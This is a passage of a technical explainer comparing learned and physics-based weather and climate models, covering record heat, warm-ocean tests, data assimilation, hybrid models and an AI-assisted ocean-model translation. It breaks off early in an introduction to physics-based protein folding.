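A single forecast of the average will rarely reach a record, but an ensemble can give a record a 10 or 40 per cent chance. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) therefore compared ensemble forecasts of land temperature in 2022, up to five days ahead. The forecasts came from ECMWF's 50-member physics ensemble, Google's WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast. They also tested the physics ensemble after a simple correction with EMOS, the method that Kocsis and Baran applied to wind.

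They evaluated the forecast probability of a record with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the record was broken, 0 if it was not). The gains in the table are relative to the uncorrected physics ensemble at 72 hours, and the last column gives the range over all lead times.

| | Gain in CRPS, all days | Gain in Brier score, heat records | Heat records above every member |
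|---|---|---|---|
| IFS ensemble | – | – | 39–45% |
| IFS ensemble after EMOS | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

For about two in five heat records, no member of the raw physics ensemble gave any warning. For WeatherNext 2, the share was between one in eleven and one in six. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature broke the local record and was higher than any member of the physics ensemble had forecast even 12 hours ahead, while both learned ensembles still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value. In Brussels, the learned ensembles' early forecasts were too hot.

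People who want to keep the physics code can close much of this gap in temperature accuracy with the EMOS correction, which is easy to read and needs no neural network. It uses six numbers for each grid cell and lead time, fitted using forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The correction recovered 14 of the 25 percentage points by which WeatherNext 2 led in CRPS, and 14 of GenCast's 17. WeatherNext 2 was still about 13 per cent better than the corrected physics ensemble, and GenCast about 3 per cent better. The comparison somewhat favours the physics code, because Wessel and colleagues did not correct the learned forecasts in the same way.

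The correction worked less well for the records themselves. It cut the share of records that exceeded every ensemble member's forecast as far as WeatherNext 2 did, but partly because it made extreme forecasts too common. The corrected ensemble predicted about 1.4 times as many heat records as occurred. The raw ensemble predicted about a third too few, and WeatherNext 2 came within 3 per cent of the actual number.

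Wessel and colleagues also found that the results depended on the reference data. When they graded the forecasts against ERA5 instead of the operational analysis, the learned ensembles lost most of their lead on records, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score at some times of day. They then tested the forecasts against observations from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 beat the physics ensemble's Brier score for records by 10 per cent at 72 hours and 19 per cent at 84 hours, and GenCast beat it by 7 and 16 per cent. But about half of the station records were above every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics ensemble. The learned ensembles' lead was much smaller at the stations than on the grid, and neither kind of model reliably forecasts a record at a particular station.

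The study covers one year and one variable. It used the 2022 IFS, before ECMWF halved its ensemble's grid spacing and made the large 2024 upgrade, so the gap may be smaller now.

Learned ensembles can also have far more members, because each forecast takes so little computing. In *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) made 7,424 learned forecasts for each day of that summer. Ten days ahead, the observed heat extremes fell outside the range of this ensemble in 0.6 per cent of cases, compared with 5.8 per cent for the 50-member IFS. The two systems had similar skill overall. A larger ensemble will always cover more outcomes, so the result mainly shows the advantage of being able to run many forecasts, not that the learned model predicts heatwaves better.

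### Beyond the record

Many records fall by only a fraction of a degree, which hardly tests a model's ability to go beyond its data. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore looked at how skill changes with the margin by which a record is broken, measured in standard deviations of the local monthly extreme. They compared the physics-based IFS ensemble with four learned ensembles (WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and a small version of GenCast) over land in 2022. Their main score is CRPS restricted to values beyond a threshold, which they moved outwards from the old record. It covers every case, including those with no new record, so it avoids the forecaster's dilemma. The table shows the learned ensembles' gain over IFS, scored against ERA5.

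| | At the old record | Two standard deviations beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2 days ahead | 18 to 34% | 55 to 62% |
| Heat, 10 days ahead | 2 to 10% | 26 to 46% |
| Cold, 2 days ahead | 34 to 41% | 20 to 42% |

If the networks had a hard cap near the old record, their lead should shrink as the threshold moves outwards, but for heat it grows. This growth is weaker evidence against a cap than it looks, because only 28 of the heat cases were that far beyond the old record, and some of them may belong to the same heatwave. Most of the gain also came from cases in which no such record occurred. Two days ahead, the physics ensemble forecast these records about eight times as often as they happened, so a model could beat it just by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 18 per cent worse than the physics ensemble's. Part of the effect may also come from the thresholds,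 which the team took from ERA5 and do not quite fit the climate of the newer IFS.

The results for cold are better evidence that learned models can extrapolate beyond their training data. In 203 cases, the cold was two standard deviations beyond the record. In forecasts two days ahead, all four learned ensembles had lower errors than the physics ensemble, both on those cases and on the whole set. WeatherNext 2's average error on the 203 cases was about half the physics ensemble's.

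For wind, the learned ensembles' advantage shrinks in longer-range forecasts of more extreme speeds. Two days ahead, three of the learned ensembles were 16 to 19 per cent better than the physics ensemble at the old record, but the small GenCast was 29 per cent worse. Ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were about 5 per cent worse than the physics ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better.

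Together, the replies refute the broad claim that learned models fail once the weather passes a local record. For temperatures beyond the local record, the best learned ensembles are at least as good as the physics ensemble and usually better. For extreme wind, whether learned or physics-based forecasts are better depends on the model and the lead time.

### Rare weather and unprecedented weather

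Messori and colleagues reach a more cautious conclusion in their November 2026 review of 73 peer-reviewed studies. They separate extremes that are rare but present in the training data from those that go beyond it. For rare events, learned models are competitive with physics models and often better, especially for temperature extremes and the tracks of tropical cyclones. Physics models are more often better at predicting a storm's peak strength. For unprecedented events, they find that physics models are generally still better, but only a handful of the studies address such events directly, the largest being the one by Zhang and colleagues. Messori and colleagues left out preprints, including the October replies, and they note that almost all published tests on record-breaking events used single forecasts rather than ensembles.

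Some events are hard to place in either group. In April 2024, Dubai received about twice as much rain as the region's most extreme case in the training data, yet GraphCast and the AIFS forecast the storm up to eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues attribute this success to similar storms in other regions. GraphCast uses the same rules at every point on the globe, so it can apply what it learned in one region to another. When Sun's team removed the strong cyclones from FourCastNet's training data, the model had no similar storms to learn from.

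A local record is a weak test of extrapolation. London first reached 40 °C in 2022, but ERA5 contains many hours of such heat in other places. The networks also start each forecast from an analysis in which the unusual weather is often already developing, so they only have to predict how it changes over a few days.

Learned models can also predict correctly when an event will arrive but not how abrupt it will be. In December 2022 a cold front crossed the High Plains of the United States, and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. In forecasts made three to four days ahead, learned models placed the front more accurately than physics models, which moved it too slowly. But the learned models didn't reproduce the sharp drop in temperature at the front's edge, which high-resolution physics models captured better. Researchers who studied the case suspect that the learned models moved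 the front at the typical speed of past fronts, which happened to be right for this one.

### A uniformly warmer ocean

A warmer climate is a harder test, because conditions across the whole planet differ from the training data at once. Several groups have built networks that simulate the atmosphere for decades instead of days, and the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) compares them. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules and the first results. Six groups submitted eight models, all trained only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. Two of the models keep some physics equations. Each model then simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, given the observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice.

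The organisers did not allow carbon dioxide as an input. Its concentration rises steadily, so a network could infer the date from it and memorise when events such as strong El Niños took place. Under these rules the models reproduced the past climate about as well as a conventional physics model, although some underestimated the warming.

The groups also ran the models with the ocean 2 °C and 4 °C warmer everywhere. In physics-based models, this warms the land more than the sea. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) reports that with 2 °C of ocean warming, the AIMIP models produced too little warming overall and did not reproduce the extra warming over land. Two of them, ACE2.1-ERA5 and cBottle, cooled the air near the ground over much of the world's land.

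The learned models' agreement about the past was a poor guide to how they would behave in a warmer climate. Landsberg and colleagues compared monthly land temperatures from five of the AIMIP models. The variance between the models was 0.73 K² for the training period, about a third of that for a set of physics models, but it roughly doubled in the warmer climate. The learned models probably agreed so well on the past because they had all learned the same seasonal cycle from ERA5. The physics models had larger biases for the past climate, so choosing a model by its fit to the historical record would have favored a learned one.

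The climate scientist Gavin (2026), in *AI and climate modeling update*, calls the networks' responses to warmer oceans "very diverse and mostly unreliable", and suggests this is because they learn to rely heavily on persistence, since the weather in the training data usually changes little in six hours. If the ocean suddenly warms, a network keeps the air close to its previous state, while a physics model calculates the extra heat and moisture that leave the water. Results from a recent workshop suggest that training on simulations with abrupt, almost random changes in ocean temperature could help networks learn cause and effect, though physics models would have to produce those simulations.

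*Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) points to a related problem in the ACE family of models. Versions that received carbon dioxide as an input seem to have relied more on its steady rise than on the ocean. Without that input, ACE2.1-ERA5 did not properly learn the air's past warming from the ocean's warming. A physics model warms when its ocean warms, even if its carbon dioxide stays at the pre-industrial level.

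However, the networks have learned some of the right relationships. Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025), in *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, warmed one patch of ocean at a time in an earlier version of ACE and measured how the energy leaving the top of the atmosphere changed. Their map of the results agreed with physical understanding, but when they used it to reconstruct the effect of past warming, they did not find the expected trend. Warming of the whole ocean, unlike small local changes, does not resemble the natural variation in the training data.

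A model that makes good short-range forecasts may not simulate climate well either. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) describes a newer model whose ensemble has a realistic spread at weather lead times but too small a spread over longer periods. The observed annual average temperature was often well outside the ensemble spread, especially in unusually warm years.

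AIMIP's warming test is the clearest case in which theory-derived code still does something that learned models can't. An important limitation is that nobody has observed a world with an ocean 2 °C warmer everywhere. Henn and colleagues acknowledge that the test has no definitive ground truth and that physics-based models supply the plausible answer. Researchers trust those models here because they can trace the warming over land to processes that they understand and have tested separately. Without the physics models, they would have had much less basis for choosing between eight conflicting simulations.

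## Weather systems that combine physics code and learned parts

In daily use, GraphCast and the AIFS depend on ECMWF's physics code, which produced the ERA5 data they learned from and still produces the analysis that each forecast starts from. The physics model fills the gaps between observations in both the ERA5 data and the analysis, so the networks also learn physical relationships from it, as *Learning from nature* (2025), a paper on one of ECMWF's experimental networks, points out.

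A simple formula separates the forecast model's contribution from that of the starting state. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *HealDA*, approximate the error of a forecast t days ahead as:

$$\|\delta x_t\| \approx \|\delta x_0\|\; e^{(\lambda + \delta\lambda)\,t}$$

Here δx₀ is the error in the starting state, λ is the rate at which chaos amplifies it, and δλ is the extra growth that comes from faults in the forecast model. Learned models have reduced δλ, but δx₀ still depends on the physics code. Gupta and colleagues put λ at a doubling of the error per day, so halving the starting error would gain about a day of lead time, as much as physics-based forecasting gained in a decade. (The slower growth rates in the earlier lead-time conversions apply to errors that are already several days old.)

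Data assimilation, which produces the starting states, also takes a lot of computing. At ECMWF it uses about 5,000 node-hours a day, or roughly 40 per cent of the centre's operational computing. A network that produces the forecast with almost no computing does not reduce the amount needed for assimilation.

### The Cycle 50r1 experiment

Before ECMWF switched to Cycle 50r1 of the IFS in May 2026, it tested how the change would affect the networks it ran every day (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026, *Farewell to the external AI models*). The test covered 21 January to 20 March 2026 and included ECMWF's own AIFS v1.1 and four outside networks. The team ran each network, unchanged, from both the analysis of the old cycle, 49r1, and a trial analysis of the new one. They evaluated upper-air forecasts against the analysis from the same cycle as the starting state, and surface forecasts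 against weather station observations.

| Model | Fine-tuned | Forecast error with Cycle 50r1 |
|---|---|---|
| IFS (physics) | – | Lower |
| Pangu-Weather (Huawei) | No | About the same |
| FourCastNet (Nvidia) | No | About the same |
| GraphCast (Google DeepMind) | Yes | Higher |
| Aurora (Microsoft) | Yes | Higher |
| AIFS v1.1 (ECMWF) | Yes | Higher |

The IFS had an advantage in this test because its forecast model changed along with the analysis. Still, the better estimate of today's weather helped none of the networks, though it might have been expected to help every model.

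Fine-tuning, a second round of training on recent operational analyses, adjusts a network for the differences between ERA5 and the current analysis. For AIFS v1.1, this second round used analyses from January 2016 to January 2023.

Suppose the operational analysis is usually 1 degree warmer than ERA5 in a valley. A network trained only on ERA5 will tend to drift towards temperatures that are too low there, while one fine-tuned on the operational analysis will get them right. If a new cycle of the physics code then lowers the analysis by 1 degree, the fine-tuned network will drift too high. For the network trained only on ERA5, a new cycle may make the mismatch larger or smaller, so its scores change little on average. Fine-tuning therefore gives the best forecasts as long as the physics code stays the same, but makes the network more sensitive to changes in that code.

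GraphCast's temperature bias hardly changed when averaged over the whole northern hemisphere, but this average hid part of the damage. Maps showed that its six-day forecasts for about 1.5 km up had become colder over north-eastern Europe and Russia, and that the errors there had grown. Pangu-Weather's maps barely changed. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues suspect that the new cycle's treatment of sea ice caused the change in GraphCast's forecasts.

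To counter the loss of accuracy, ECMWF included prototype 50r1 data in the seven-year dataset it used to fine-tune AIFS v2. Other organisations that fine-tune on ECMWF's analyses can expect the same loss. The new physics code therefore has to run for some months before anyone can retrain a network to match it.

An earlier IFS upgrade caused a failure that Pinnington calls "rain pox." Soon after the AIFS became operational, its maps showed blobs of rain far from any real weather system. The new IFS cycle had changed the soil moisture in the starting state, and the network had learned an unphysical link from soil moisture to rainfall. ECMWF corrected the starting conditions and retrained the network with less weight on soil moisture, so that it would learn the dominant relationship, in which rain wets the soil. Forecast scores also improved slightly. The physics-based part of the system helped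 with the diagnosis because the input that had changed was a named physical quantity.

ECMWF stopped running the four outside networks when Cycle 50r1 went live. The new cycle had made two of them worse, and the developers had already replaced GraphCast and FourCastNet with ensemble models. Pangu-Weather and Aurora did not forecast rain. Weather services in Germany, Canada and the United States had also begun publishing forecasts from their own networks, so users had other models to compare with the AIFS. Anyone can still run the old networks on ECMWF's open data.

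The training data will change when ERA6 replaces ERA5. According to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026), the first part of ERA6, covering 2007 onwards, should appear towards the end of 2027. ERA6 uses a recent version of the IFS, so fine-tuning should have less of a mismatch to correct.

### Forecasting without an analysis

Several groups have tried to replace the analysis with a network as well. Aardvark Weather produces a ten-day global forecast from raw observations. *Aardvark weather* (2024) reports that this takes about one second on four graphics processors, compared with roughly 1,000 node-hours for ECMWF's physics-based assimilation and single forecast. The peer-reviewed version, *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction*, presents it as one learned model that replaces the entire pipeline.

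Aardvark has a grid spacing of 1.5 degrees and is less accurate than the IFS for most of the forecast. Gupta and colleagues note that it matches or beats HRES only at the longest lead times, when its maps are visibly smooth. Smoothing lowers RMSE, so even that result is weak evidence of how well Aardvark forecasts individual weather systems.

Gupta's team, from Nvidia, NOAA and the research organisation MITRE, examined the starting state separately. Their network, HealDA, turns 24 hours of observations, about ten million measurements, into a map of the atmosphere in under a second. The team started existing learned models from this map and changed nothing else. The forecasts lost less than a day of lead time compared with those the same models made from ERA5. When FourCastNet3, a learned ensemble model, started from HealDA's map, its forecasts were also less than a day behind those of ECMWF's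 physics ensemble.

The formula above explains the loss fairly well. For the pressure pattern at 500 hPa, HealDA's analysis differs from ERA5 by about 50 m²/s² and ECMWF's operational analysis by about 25. If errors double daily, a starting error twice as large sets the forecast back by one day. Errors grew at nearly the same rate from either starting point, so most of the loss came from the starting state. The comparison may make the operational analysis look better than it is, since it and ERA5 come from related code and use much of the same data. Near the ground, the two analyses differed from ERA5 by similar amounts.

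Small choices in scoring can hide a gap of this size. Huracan, another system of this type, matched or beat the accuracy of ECMWF's ensemble for most variables and lead times when its developers scored each system against its own analysis. Gupta and colleagues show that CRPS improves when the reference data are blurry, as a learned analysis usually is, and that the improvement can equal a day of apparent lead time.

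HealDA and other learned assimilation systems need no physics code to make a forecast, but their training target was the ERA5 reanalysis. ECMWF's AI-DOP (Direct Observation Prediction) project removes the dependence on analyses too, by training networks on observations alone to predict later ones from earlier ones. *GraphDOP* (2024) introduced the first of these networks, which produced skilful forecasts five days ahead.

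*AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of GraphDOP. An encoder attaches 12 hours of observations to the nearest points of a mesh spaced about 100 km apart, and stores the result as 1,024 numbers per point. A transformer moves these numbers forward in time in three-hour steps. A decoder then turns them into predicted measurements, such as a thermometer reading or the radiation that a satellite will record. Training compares these predictions with the actual measurements. The decoder can predict a measurement at any place, so it can produce a complete map by predicting the temperature at every point of a grid.

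The team compared GraphDOP with the IFS in June 2022, using observations as the truth. These results are for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics:

| Variable | Result |
|---|---|
| Temperature at 2 m | GraphDOP better until day 4 (an error of 1.8 K against 2.4 K at the start), then level |
| Wind at 10 m | GraphDOP better throughout the ten days |
| Temperature, wind and pressure pattern higher up | Level for 24 to 36 hours, then the IFS better, mainly for wind at 200 hPa and the pressure pattern at 500 hPa |

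In the tropics, GraphDOP did especially well on temperature at 850 hPa and the pressure pattern at 500 hPa for the first five days.

The surface results probably overstate GraphDOP's lead over the IFS. The team put the IFS forecasts on the network's grid, about 30 km for these variables, which removed the detail that a 9 km model has around hills and coasts. GraphDOP was also trained directly on station readings, as WeatherNext 3 was, while the IFS forecasts were uncorrected. Its training minimises squared error, which favours smooth forecasts at long lead times. The test covered one summer month, and GraphDOP's errors were larger in winter.

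A related model, AIFS-DOP, learned from about 40 years of observations and has been tested over a longer period. Rivera (2026), a former forecaster at Spain's weather service, summarises the results in *Predecir el tiempo directamente desde las observaciones*. Over a year of forecasts in 2021 and 2022, with a grid spacing of about 100 km, the model was competitive with the IFS on several measures at the surface and higher up, and did best in the tropics. Rivera cautions that the comparison was with the IFS of that time, not the current version.

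ECMWF now runs AI-DOP in real time as an experimental system. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (3 November 2026) describes two versions, with grids of about 100 km and 30 km. Each processes the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour windows, then begins its forecast within minutes of the last observations arriving. In principle, AI-DOP could produce forecasts hourly or even half-hourly. In one early case, it captured the structure and winds of Storm Boelo three days before the storm arrived on 24 October.

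Live data caused problems that carefully prepared data had not. Some buoys reported pressures that were far too low, and the network produced small storms around them. ECMWF fixed this by comparing new observations with AI-DOP's previous forecast and rejecting those that differed too much. This brought back part of the procedure used in physics-based assimilation, which relies on its previous forecast in a similar way, but with a network producing the forecast instead of physics code.

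AI-DOP might eventually supply training data as well. ECMWF's *Machine learning opens new opportunities for global reanalysis* reports that AIFS-DOP reconstructed the weather from 1981 to 2022 in one working day. ECMWF checked the reconstruction against observations that neither AIFS-DOP nor ERA5 had used. Its errors in upper-level wind were close to ERA5's at the same resolution, and its errors in some surface variables were between those of ERA5 and its predecessor, ERA-Interim. The reconstruction is too humid where the air is very dry, and its hurricanes are too weak. ECMWF presents the method as a complement to ERA5 and ERA6, which it expects to remain the main training data.

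AI-DOP is the least readable design here. A forecaster using the AIFS can still compare the temperature over Paris in the analysis with a thermometer reading. AI-DOP's starting state is a set of numbers that, as Rivera notes, need not correspond to temperature, wind or humidity. People can check the maps it produces, and in the reconstruction ECMWF found the expected balance between wind and pressure, including how it changes with latitude. But people cannot follow how the observations led to the forecast. AI-DOP is still less accurate than the IFS in the upper air, and the AIFS is more accurate than both, so for now the physics-based analysis contributes to the learned models' lead.

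### Networks inside a physics model

A hybrid model works the other way round: it keeps the equations of motion and uses a network for the parts that physicists understand least. Training such a network requires a physics program that is differentiable, meaning that it can calculate how its output would change if any of its numbers changed slightly. The coffee program shows what that involves. After n one-minute steps, the temperature and its derivative with respect to r are:

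$$T_n = T_s + (T_0 - T_s)(1-r)^n, \qquad \frac{dT_n}{dr} = -n\,(T_0 - T_s)(1-r)^{n-1}$$

With the coffee at 90 °C, the room at 22 °C and r at 0.01, the derivative of the temperature with respect to r after 30 minutes is −1,524, so raising r by 0.001 lowers the temperature by about 1.5 degrees. If the program gives 72.3 °C and the thermometer reads 70.8 °C, raising r to about 0.011 should correct the error. Training a neural network uses the same calculation with millions of numbers in place of r. If the physics program also supplies derivatives, training can pass errors in the final forecast back through it to a network inside.

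NeuralGCM, a model from Google, works in this way. It belongs to a growing family of simulation programs written in JAX, a Python library that derives the derivatives automatically, which Koldunov, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *FESOM2-JAX v1.0*, survey. Its state x changes according to:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \Phi(x) + \Psi_\theta(x)$$

Φ is a solver for the large-scale flow. It calculates how pressure differences and the Earth's rotation move the air, as the IFS does. Ψ, a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, replaces the parametrisations (the P terms in the IFS equations). It calculates how clouds, radiation, turbulence and other unresolved processes change the temperature, moisture and wind in one column of air at a time. The developers trained the model end to end against ERA5, lengthening the forecasts from six hours to five days during training. The network therefore learned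 to work with this particular solver and to compensate for some of its errors.

Kochkov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that NeuralGCM was competitive with the best learned models for forecasts of one to ten days, and with ECMWF's physics ensemble for up to 15 days. It used coarse grids, with a spacing of 0.7 degrees in the finest version and 1.4 degrees, or about 140 km, in the ensemble version. In these comparisons, it closed most of the accuracy gap that existed before GenCast.

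NeuralGCM is hard to run on finer grids because it still solves equations in short time steps, which must get shorter as the grid gets finer. Going from 0.7 to 0.1 degrees would require 49 times as many columns and about seven times as many steps, or about 340 times the computation. Training needs still more memory or computation, because the program has to store or recompute the intermediate states to pass errors back through them. GraphCast avoids the short steps by predicting six hours ahead at a time.

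NeuralGCM's large-scale flow is as easy to inspect as that of the IFS. At any step, a person can print the warming due to the solver and the warming due to the network, both in degrees per hour. If a forecast goes wrong over the Pacific, comparing the two shows which one introduced the error. An error in the network is hard to trace further because the network has no counterpart to CAPE or the other named quantities in a convection scheme. Although NeuralGCM keeps the equations of motion, Kochkov and colleagues found that it does not extrapolate to climates very different from today's, perhaps because the effects of extra heat and moisture in a warmer climate pass largely through the network.

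ECMWF is testing a hybrid that leaves the IFS complete, parametrisations included, and adds a small learned correction after every time step. Farchi, Chrust and colleagues (2026), in *Batched NN 4D-Var*, write one step as:

$$x_{k+1} = I(x_k) + F(p, x_k)$$

Here I is the ordinary IFS step, and F is a network with parameters p that estimates the error the step will introduce. The simplest way to train F is to use the corrections that data assimilation makes to past forecasts. If a 12-hour forecast of 80 steps usually ends up 0.8 degrees too cold in some situation, the network should add 0.01 degrees per step. This assumes that the error builds up evenly, which it often does not, because an early error changes the rest of the forecast.

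Farchi and colleagues therefore use this method only as a first stage, and continue the training with the network running inside the IFS. They adapt the cost function of 4D-Var so that it searches for the network's parameters instead of the starting state:

$$J(p) = \frac{1}{2}(p-p_b)^T P^{-1}(p-p_b) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left[H_i(x_i) - y_i\right]^T R_i^{-1}\left[H_i(x_i) - y_i\right]$$

The first part now penalises large changes from the previous parameters p_b, and P sets how freely the parameters can change. The second part is as before, except that the states x_i come from the corrected forecast. The starting state comes from an existing analysis and stays fixed. If the procedure could adjust the state and the network together, it might change the starting state to compensate for errors in the model.

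The team first processed the assimilation windows in date order. Forecast errors within the training period fell by more than 10 per cent in some cases, about as much as the AIFS's typical lead over the IFS, but the gains disappeared on new data. The IFS makes different errors in different seasons, and a network that learns in date order can fit recent weeks too closely. The team then took the windows in random order and averaged the parameter changes over several windows before applying them. This consistently improved forecasts for periods outside the training data without smoothing them. The tests used an intermediate resolution, so it is not yet known how much of the gap between the IFS and the AIFS the method would close in the full operational model.

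This hybrid keeps more of the code readable than NeuralGCM does. Its physics model is intact and can run without the network's correction, so anyone can compare forecasts made with and without the correction to see what the network changed and where.

A simpler alternative is spectral nudging, which pulls the large-scale pattern in a physics forecast towards a learned forecast made beforehand and leaves the small scales alone. Farchi and colleagues note that weather centres can often add it with few changes to their code. The combined forecast should keep much of the learned model's accuracy for large-scale weather. But the learned model then largely determines where a storm goes, while the readable physics code fills in the local rain and wind.

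### An ocean model translated by AI agents

Hybrids have advanced more slowly in climate modelling than many researchers hoped. Gavin wrote in November 2026 that few physics-based climate models successfully include learned parametrisations, and that most of those are experimental. One reason is that the physics-based models are written in Fortran and the networks in Python, and the two are hard to connect. Another is that learned parts crash the simulation or produce nonsense more often than ordinary parametrisations do, which is a problem because a climate run has to stay stable for decades of simulated time.

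Translating a climate model into a modern programming language used to take several years and cost millions of dollars, which most groups could not afford. In August 2026, Koldunov and colleagues at Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute published a translation of FESOM2, a global model of the ocean and sea ice, from Fortran into JAX. AI agents translated the code with the programming tool Claude Code and Anthropic's models Opus 4.8 and Fable. Other groups had used language models to translate smaller programs, including a 19,000-line model of the land surface.

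The work was done in pieces, each roughly one Fortran subroutine. An intermediate version in C recorded every value it calculated, and each JAX piece had to reproduce those values. Pieces that work on one point at a time had to match to about 15 significant digits, and those that add up many numbers to about 12, because JAX adds in a different order. The finished model has around 640 tests.

The team then ran the Fortran and JAX versions for 1958 to 2019. Both had an error of 0.61 °C in sea surface temperature against observations, and they typically differed from each other by 0.004 °C. Sea ice area differed by at most about 1 per cent in any month of the average year.

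The long run was needed to expose a fault in an earlier version of the translation, which leaked fresh water so slowly that the error appeared only as a drift in salinity over decades. Every piece had passed its own tests, so the mistake had to be in a connection between pieces. The team found it by checking which conserved quantities failed to balance, which they could do because the code tracks named physical quantities such as fresh water and heat.

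The translation mainly adds the ability to calculate derivatives. For example, researchers may want to know how the strength of mixing at each point of the ocean affects the ocean's total heat. The model's coarsest mesh has 126,858 surface points, so changing the mixing at one point at a time would take 126,858 extra runs. The JAX version can calculate all these effects in a single backward pass, and the team confirmed that its derivatives match those from small trial changes. The Fortran version never had this ability because the necessary code takes so much work to write and maintain by hand.

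The same program runs on a laptop or on 256 graphics processors. One processor can simulate 21 years of the ocean in a day of computing on the coarsest mesh. On very large machines the JAX version stops gaining speed sooner than the Fortran version, because its processors spend too much time exchanging data. It also lacks tides, icebergs and ocean biology, and it needs the weather above the ocean as an input.

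All of the physics stays readable, and Koldunov and colleagues keep the Fortran code as the reference version so that improvements can go back into it. The translation has the same errors as the original, so it does not yet reduce the accuracy gap. Researchers could now use the derivatives to tune the model's uncertain constants against observations, or to train a network to replace its weakest formulas, and the team is working on both.

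## How physics-based protein folding works and how far it got

Proteins do most of the chemical work in living cells, such as digesting food and copying DNA. They are made of chains of amino acids, which come in 20 types, and a typical chain is a few hundred amino acids long. In water, the chain usually folds into one compact shape, called its native structure, which largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can read a protein's sequence cheaply, but measuring its shape in a laboratory can take months or years. They have therefore tried since the 1960s to calculate the shape from the sequence, a task known as the protein folding problem.

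### Why physics should be enough

The American biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed around 1960 that a protein's amino acid sequence contains the information needed to fold it. He used chemicals to unfold ribonuclease, an enzyme of 124 amino acids, and it lost its activity. When he removed the chemicals, the chains refolded and regained nearly all of their activity. Four chemical bridges hold this enzyme together. The eight amino acids that form them can pair up in 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 ways, yet almost every chain formed the correct pairs. Anfinsen concluded that the native structure is the one with the lowest free energy, which is energy adjusted for the effects of heat and disorder. In principle, anyone with an accurate formula for the energy could therefore find the structure by computer.

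In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein can't find this structure by trying every shape. In a common version of his argument, each of 100 residues can take three positions, and the chain tries ten trillion shapes per second:

$$\frac{3^{100}}{10^{13}\ \text{per second}} \approx \frac{5\times 10^{47}}{10^{13}} = 5\times 10^{34}\ \text{seconds} \approx 1.6\times 10^{27}\ \text{years}$$

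The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old, and proteins fold in microseconds to minutes. The search can't be random, so the forces between atoms must guide the chain towards its native structure. If a simulation calculates those forces, they should guide the simulated chain in the same way.

### The force field

Quantum mechanics governs the forces between atoms, but quantum calculations are far too slow for a whole protein in water. Chemists use a force field instead, a formula that gives the energy from the positions of the atoms. Most standard force fields have roughly this form:

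$$E = \sum_{\text{bonds}} k_b(b-b_0)^2 + \sum_{\text{angles}} k_\theta(\theta-\theta_0)^2 + \sum_{\text{torsions}} \frac{V_n}{2}\left[1+\cos(n\phi-\gamma)\right]$$
$$\qquad + \sum_{i<j}\left\{4\varepsilon_{ij}\left[\left(\frac{\sigma_{ij}}{r_{ij}}\right)^{12}-\left(\frac{\sigma_{ij}}{r_{ij}}\right)^{6}\right]+\frac{q_i q_j}{4\pi\epsilon_0 r_{ij}}\right\}$$

- The first sum treats each bond as a spring with natural length b₀ and stiffness k_b.
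- The second does the same for the angle θ between two neighbouring bonds.
- The third covers torsions, or twists around a bond. The energy rises and falls n times in a full turn, and V_n is the height of each barrier. These twists do most of the work of folding.
- The terms with σ and ε are the van der Waals forces. Two atoms at a distance r attract each other weakly, but repel each other strongly if they overlap.
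- The last term is the electrical force between the charges q on the two atoms.

The last two terms apply to pairs of atoms that are not close neighbours along the chain, and they include the surrounding water.

The constants in a force field come from experiments and quantum calculations. Chemists take natural bond lengths and angles mostly from crystals of small molecules, and the stiffness of bonds from their vibration frequencies. Quantum calculations on small fragments supply most of the charges and torsion barriers. Developers often adjust the van der Waals constants until a simulated liquid has the right density and heat of evaporation. They then correct some of the torsions against measurements on real proteins. A force field is therefore partly fitted to data, like the parametrisations in a weather model, but every constant has a physical meaning.

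### One step of molecular dynamics

Molecular dynamics applies Newton's second law to every atom. The program calculates the force on each atom from the slope of the energy, divides by the atom's mass to get its acceleration a, and moves the atom forward by a short time Δt:

$$x(t+\Delta t) = x(t) + v(t)\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}a(t)\,\Delta t^2$$
$$v(t+\Delta t) = v(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[a(t)+a(t+\Delta t)\right]\Delta t$$

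Suppose a carbon atom is at rest and its bond to a fixed neighbour is 0.1 ångström (Å) too long. With a typical stiffness of 310 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) per square ångström, the force on the atom is 2 × 310 × 0.1 = 62 kcal/mol per ångström. Dividing by carbon's mass and converting units gives an acceleration of 0.0022 Å per square femtosecond (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). In a step of 2 femtoseconds, the atom moves ½ × 0.0022 × 2² = 0.004 Å back towards its neighbour. The program then recalculates every force and takes the next step.

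A step of 20 femtoseconds would move the atom 0.43 Å, far past its resting position, and the next force would throw it back even harder until the simulation blew up. The steps have to be short compared with the fastest vibrations, those of hydrogen atoms, which take about 10 femtoseconds. At 2 femtoseconds per step, simulating one millisecond takes:

$$\frac{10^{-3}\ \text{s}}{2\times 10^{-15}\ \text{s}} = 5\times 10^{11} = 500\ \text{billion steps}$$

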